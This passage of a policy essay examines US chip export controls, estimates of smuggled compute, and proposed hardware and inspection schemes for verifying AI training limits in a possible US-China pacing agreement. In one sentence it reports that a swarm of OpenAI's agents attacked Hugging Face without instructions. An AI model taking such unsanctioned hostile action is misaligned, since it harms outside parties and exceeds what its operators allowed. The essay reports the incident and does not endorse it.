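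In a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic called computing power "the most important ingredient" for building the most advanced models. Chhabra told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The claim that few companies make the chips is the safest of the four. The claim that governments can count the chips looks weaker after the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, because neither BIS nor Nvidia can say where hundreds of thousands of them went.

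The widest gap is between counting chips and enforcing rules on their use. An inspector who finds 40,000 chips where they should be still doesn't know what they are computing. Shavit compared the problem with uranium. The same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and since 1970 international inspectors have checked which one countries are making. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces to tell a permitted computation from a prohibited one. Enforcing any rule about what chips compute therefore requires a record made while they are running.

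### How many chips a forbidden run would take

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the level at which BIS would have controlled model weights under the diffusion rule. An H100 working at 35 per cent of its peak does about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a developer who wanted to finish in that time would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3.5 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 37{,}000$$

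H100s. The published smuggling estimates are much larger than this:

| Chips | Number, in H100 equivalents | 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations they could do at once |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single shipments that smugglers send | 10,000 | about a quarter of one |
| CNAS median for 2024 | 140,000 | almost 4 |
| Epoch AI, low end, through 2025 | 290,000 | almost 8 |
| Epoch AI, median, through 2025 | 660,000 | 18 |
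| Epoch AI, high end, through 2025 | 1.6 million | 43 |

The shipment size comes from Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who told Transformer that some deliveries of that size go straight into data-centre racks. Four such shipments would be enough for the run. The CNAS figure counts chips of several kinds, so its row is only a rough guide.

In early October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion of controlled American products found by the authorities and the press was negligible compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the chips in Epoch's list of alleged cases alone would be enough for seven of the runs in the example, though some of the allegations may be wrong.

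Few buyers of smuggled chips could do the run, though, because the chips were split among many customers and training needs thousands of them in one place with fast links. The 37,000 H100s would draw about 26 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size is hard to hide completely. Compute governance depends on large runs leaving this kind of physical evidence. Hiding a run gets easier with each chip generation, however. Measured by TPP, the same run would take about 16,000 B200s or 4,200 Rubin chips, and the Rubin chips would fill fewer than 60 racks.

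Chips that inspectors don't know about also limit what any agreement could guarantee because, as Shavit pointed out, they set a minimum size for the runs that inspectors can be sure of catching. All 660,000 chips in Epoch's median estimate, running together for 90 days, could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, 18 times the limit in the example. Nobody is likely to gather them all, but an American negotiator couldn't rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in China because of smuggling that happened before the talks began.

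### What a check can confirm

Each row of the table covers a check on chips that is harder for an outsider to carry out than the one in the row before it.

| What an outsider wants to know | Measures in these disputes that bear on it | What only the chipmaker can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Chip Security Act, but only for places like China; Fleet Intelligence | The secret key in the chip, firmware that signs a reply, and a list of serial numbers |
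| How many chips work together | Diffusion rule's reports from approved operators; remote-access rule, which counts linked sites as one; Fleet Intelligence's data on links | Signed proof of which chips are linked |
| Who uses them | Remote-access rule; lists of remote users for H200 licences | Very little, because cloud companies hold the customer records |
| What they compute | Diffusion rule's permission for the largest training runs by approved operators; remote-access rule's online reports for recommendation systems | Firmware that keeps a trustworthy record of a chip's work |
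| Whether users keep to a limit | None | Chips that refuse forbidden work |

The GAIN AI Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act are missing because they govern who may buy chips or tools, and officials could enforce them without checking a chip after the sale. Warren supports the three bills in the 2026 defence package, and before Huang's hearing she summed up the Chip Security Act as requiring that exported chips be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Eastland reported. Identifying the country is the lowest level of the ladder, and none of the three bills requires checks at a higher level.

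BIS went higher in the diffusion rule and the remote-access rule, but it relied on paperwork. Neither rule gives it a way to examine the chips to check whether a report is true.

### How inspectors could see what chips compute

Shavit's design deals with exactly this problem, and it has four parts:

1. Firmware in each chip occasionally saves a copy of the piece of the model that is in the chip's memory.
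2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each saved copy to a recorded run. The two sides then check, by repeating some of the training, that the recorded run would really have produced that copy.
4. Countries that make chips keep account of all of them, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

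The developer hands over hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, so inspectors don't see the model itself. They also don't need to check many chips. Suppose a company owns 500,000 chips and uses 37,000 of them, or 7.4 per cent, for a forbidden run. If each of the 37,000 has saved at least one copy, an inspector who picks 40 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the run used only 5,000 chips, the inspector would have to pick about 300 for the same chance.

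The calculation covers only the chips on the inspector's list, so Shavit's scheme would fail without the fourth part of its design, the location checks and sales records.

Shavit wanted the design to withstand government hackers, but he acknowledged that many chips already sold lack the security features it requires. He also acknowledged that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it without detection and run it on ordinary gaming cards. He presented the design as a set of open problems for others to solve.

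Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid reading a chip's memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into small groups, or pods, and limiting how fast data can move between them. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates called gradients, so if the links are slow enough, the pods can't train one large model together. Operators could set this limit with ordinary networking equipment, without Nvidia changing anything, and inspectors could confirm it with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. The limit would need regular revision, though, because researchers keep looking for ways to train over slower links.

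The most ambitious proposals, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, build the rules into the chip. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The 2025 paper on it proposed placing a separate processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, to check the chip's activity against agreed rules. The design would block forbidden work, and governments could change the rules later without replacing the chips. The paper also recommended better protection for chips' secret keys.

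David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, used "kill switch" to mean a chip that refuses to work for its owner, and he has a point that somebody would have to control it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) similarly warns that checking workloads could allow far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips. It suggests that designers limit a regulator's powers, for instance by having owners submit proof voluntarily instead of letting the regulator monitor them remotely. Shavit's scheme mostly fits that advice because the developer supplies the records, but a FlexHEG that blocks forbidden work does not.

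Work on these designs has continued. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts chip-level mechanisms by feasibility, but no company sells a data-centre chip with a FlexHEG.

### Buying time

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) is the best-known argument that chip controls make a safer pace possible. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and a pace, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels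 of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent the time on making AI safe.

Amodei calls for chip controls because he thinks China would use a slowdown to catch up. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips, to act against smuggling and to help democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, explains that in Amodei's view democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more.

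Anthropic's own figures make this difficult. In July, Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months. If American developers used up that whole lead, they would still gain less than the shorter of the two delays Amodei hoped for. His plan therefore needs either an agreement under which China also slows down or a longer lead, which is why he wants tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation. The 12-to-18-month lead that Chhabra thought possible without distillation would cover the shorter delay.

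There is some evidence that companies would use a lead to slow down. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks. These delays lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's followed a series of security incidents. President Trump has shown no such willingness, and answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026).

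Anthropic has not said how large a lead would be enough for it to stop and wait, and OpenAI did not say in its November blueprint either. Without such a figure, a developer can always say that it needs a slightly larger lead first.

### Speeding a race

The opposite view is that the controls push China to move faster and make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has already held back an international framework for safe AI.

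Bauschard worries that a very large American lead in AI could provoke China, which he sees as worse than a failed negotiation. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Such a lead could look to China like "a closing window". If he is right, a lead as large as the one Amodei wants for safety would itself make the situation dangerous.

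A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler, took this reasoning further. If superintelligence is close, alesziegler wrote, the world needs an immediate international pause, and easing chip controls could help because competition between the United States and China is the main obstacle. Falcucci made a milder argument in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He thought the controls might be sound policy, but that putting them at the front of a possible partnership "risks trading political room for manoeuvre for material leverage".

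Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that easing controls would not win much trust. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out and kept building up its own suppliers. It offered nothing on AI safety in return, but Washington had asked only for 25 per cent of the revenue. The episode is therefore a poor test of what China would give for a better offer, though it suggests that chips on American terms are a weak reward.

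The controls also haven't stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. In September 2026, with restrictions on the best chips still in place, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the agreement and repeated that Washington should work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Shavit mentions that Russia let Americans randomly inspect its missiles under the START treaties because it wanted to be certain that the Americans were keeping to the same limits.

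A hotline needs far less trust than an inspection, however, and the missile treaties gave both sides the same rights, whereas export controls apply only to one. For that reason, the best answer to both camps may be the suggestion in Shavit's paper that the United States might be able to lift some of its restrictions if Chinese companies could prove they were using chips only for agreed purposes. None of the three bills in the defence package offers China such a trade, and the AI Overwatch Act would prevent anyone from offering it Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

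On balance, the argument that controls buy time has better evidence for its first half, since the shortage in China is real. The race argument relies mostly on predictions about what Beijing is thinking, but it can matter even if it is wrong about a war over Taiwan. If the controls make Chinese leaders even slightly less willing to accept inspectors, they make inspections less likely, and inspections are the only thing that could give Amodei more time than the lead does.

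### Cheaper training, Huawei and rented chips

Even a perfect check on large runs would miss models that need less computing power. DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best American models of its time, and its final training run took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the limit in the example. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, the number of chips needed would fall from 37,000 to about 4,600 in three years. The limit would have to fall over time to keep catching equally capable models, and it would eventually catch ordinary businesses too. A count of training operations also misses some gains in ability. InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged a similar problem with a measure of how well a model predicts text, which doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

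Shavit replies that the biggest runs are the most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before, which are the ones society most needs time to adapt to. By the time a small company can repeat the run cheaply, others may have built defences. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It's less reassuring for biological weapons, where a vaccine may take much longer to make than the weapon.

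A scheme that relied on Nvidia would not cover chips that Huawei designs. According to The Decoder, an analysis that Anthropic cited expects Huawei's total computing power to drop to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027. But a small share could still undermine a limit on training runs if it were enough for a forbidden run. On paper, the 910C chips that Huawei planned to make in 2026 would be enough for a dozen. So China would have to put its own chips under the same checks, and an agreement would need the help of Huawei's engineers as much as Nvidia's.

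Renting chips abroad is a smaller problem than it looks. Under the remote-access rule, a Chinese company that wanted the computing power of 37,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread the work over about 49 unconnected sites, which would make training a single model very slow. Rented chips even have some safety advantages. If a Chinese developer uses a data centre in Malaysia, the operator has records and can cut off access, and inspectors can visit, whereas chips that go to Shenzhen are out of reach. A government mainly concerned with monitoring dangerous training might therefore prefer renting to smuggling and set its rules accordingly, while one mainly concerned with staying ahead would try to stop both.

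The bills' sponsors wrote them to keep chips from China, but the incident that worried Amodei most took place at an American company using chips it could lawfully buy, so no export control would have applied. The motive also affects how long the measures will last. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and in September 2025 he thought that might not be for much longer. Congress has since moved toward restricting that access, but a trade deal could still change the White House's position, and the act's flexible wording would then let Commerce do little. A safety measure would have to last through good relations with Beijing, because it would be most useful then.

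A chip register or a working location check built to enforce export rules would serve a treaty just as well, and some supporters of the Chip Security Act back it partly for that reason. It is unclear whether China would accept tools that Congress designed against it.

### What a pacing agreement would need from Nvidia

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, which Amodei has since called both infeasible and undesirable. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that the letter gave little justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many things. It proposed a narrower version, in which the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely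 to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and push any company that crossed one to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers.

An agreement of this sort with China would need several things from Nvidia that no bill now in Congress requires.

The most basic gap is coverage of chips in the United States. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, and Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory only for neoclouds abroad. But most of the largest training runs happen in the United States, and Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept checks on Chinese data centres alone. Nvidia would have to help a Chinese or neutral inspector confirm how many chips Microsoft has in, say, Virginia, and Microsoft would have to agree.

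Nvidia would also have to account for every advanced chip it has sold, including those sold through server makers and resellers. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of exported chips. The IFP report recommends that BIS keep track of sales of American chips, which would be a step toward a full accounting but would still leave out domestic sales.

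Checking what chips compute would require Nvidia to write firmware that records their work and runs on both its new chips and the older Hopper chips, for which Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation. Engineers from both governments would then have to examine the firmware, and probably parts of the chip design, for backdoors. Nvidia has published the source code of its monitoring agent, but opening up the chip itself would expose its most valuable secrets. Huawei would have to write similar firmware and give American engineers the same access.

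Verification mechanisms take time to develop, and the IFP report devotes six of its 23 recommendations to them, including prize competitions, shared hardware for testing and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that the government give Nvidia a defence contract to build the mechanisms. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to make Nvidia prioritise the work. This might well get the best engineers onto the problem, but Chinese inspectors would then have to trust a device that the Pentagon had paid for.

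Chips may be the wrong place to look for automated research. A company that automates its research runs many copies of a model that write code and carry out experiments, and a company that serves customers also runs many copies that write code. The chips do much the same calculations in both cases, so a processor that checks them against a rule would detect little difference. The difference that matters is who gave the instructions and what happens to the results. Compute governance is therefore much better suited to limiting the size of training runs than to limiting automated research.

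OpenAI's proposed limits lie somewhere in between. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to define them mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom noted that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. Shavit's scheme could help, since inspectors could test the model that a recorded training run produced instead of relying on the company's figures. OpenAI has complained that it had to pause without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

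Amodei's embedded evaluators would learn much more than a chip could reveal, including what the company's agents were working on, and he calls them the key step for making promises verifiable. They would not need Nvidia's cooperation, but they can work only where a company and its government let them in. Nobody has yet proposed that DeepSeek admit evaluators from METR, the American evaluation group that Amodei named as an example. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers both methods that need the other side's consent and methods that don't, and the IFP report likewise recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without help. For a country that won't admit evaluators, counting large clusters from outside may be the only option.

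Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than any of the current bills. According to Infobae, he has said he will propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The law would be the first measure in these disputes that could enforce a limit on use. It would also let somebody other than the owner decide whether a chip runs, so Reber's objection to kill switches, which mostly did not apply to the Chip Security Act, would apply to Foster's bill.
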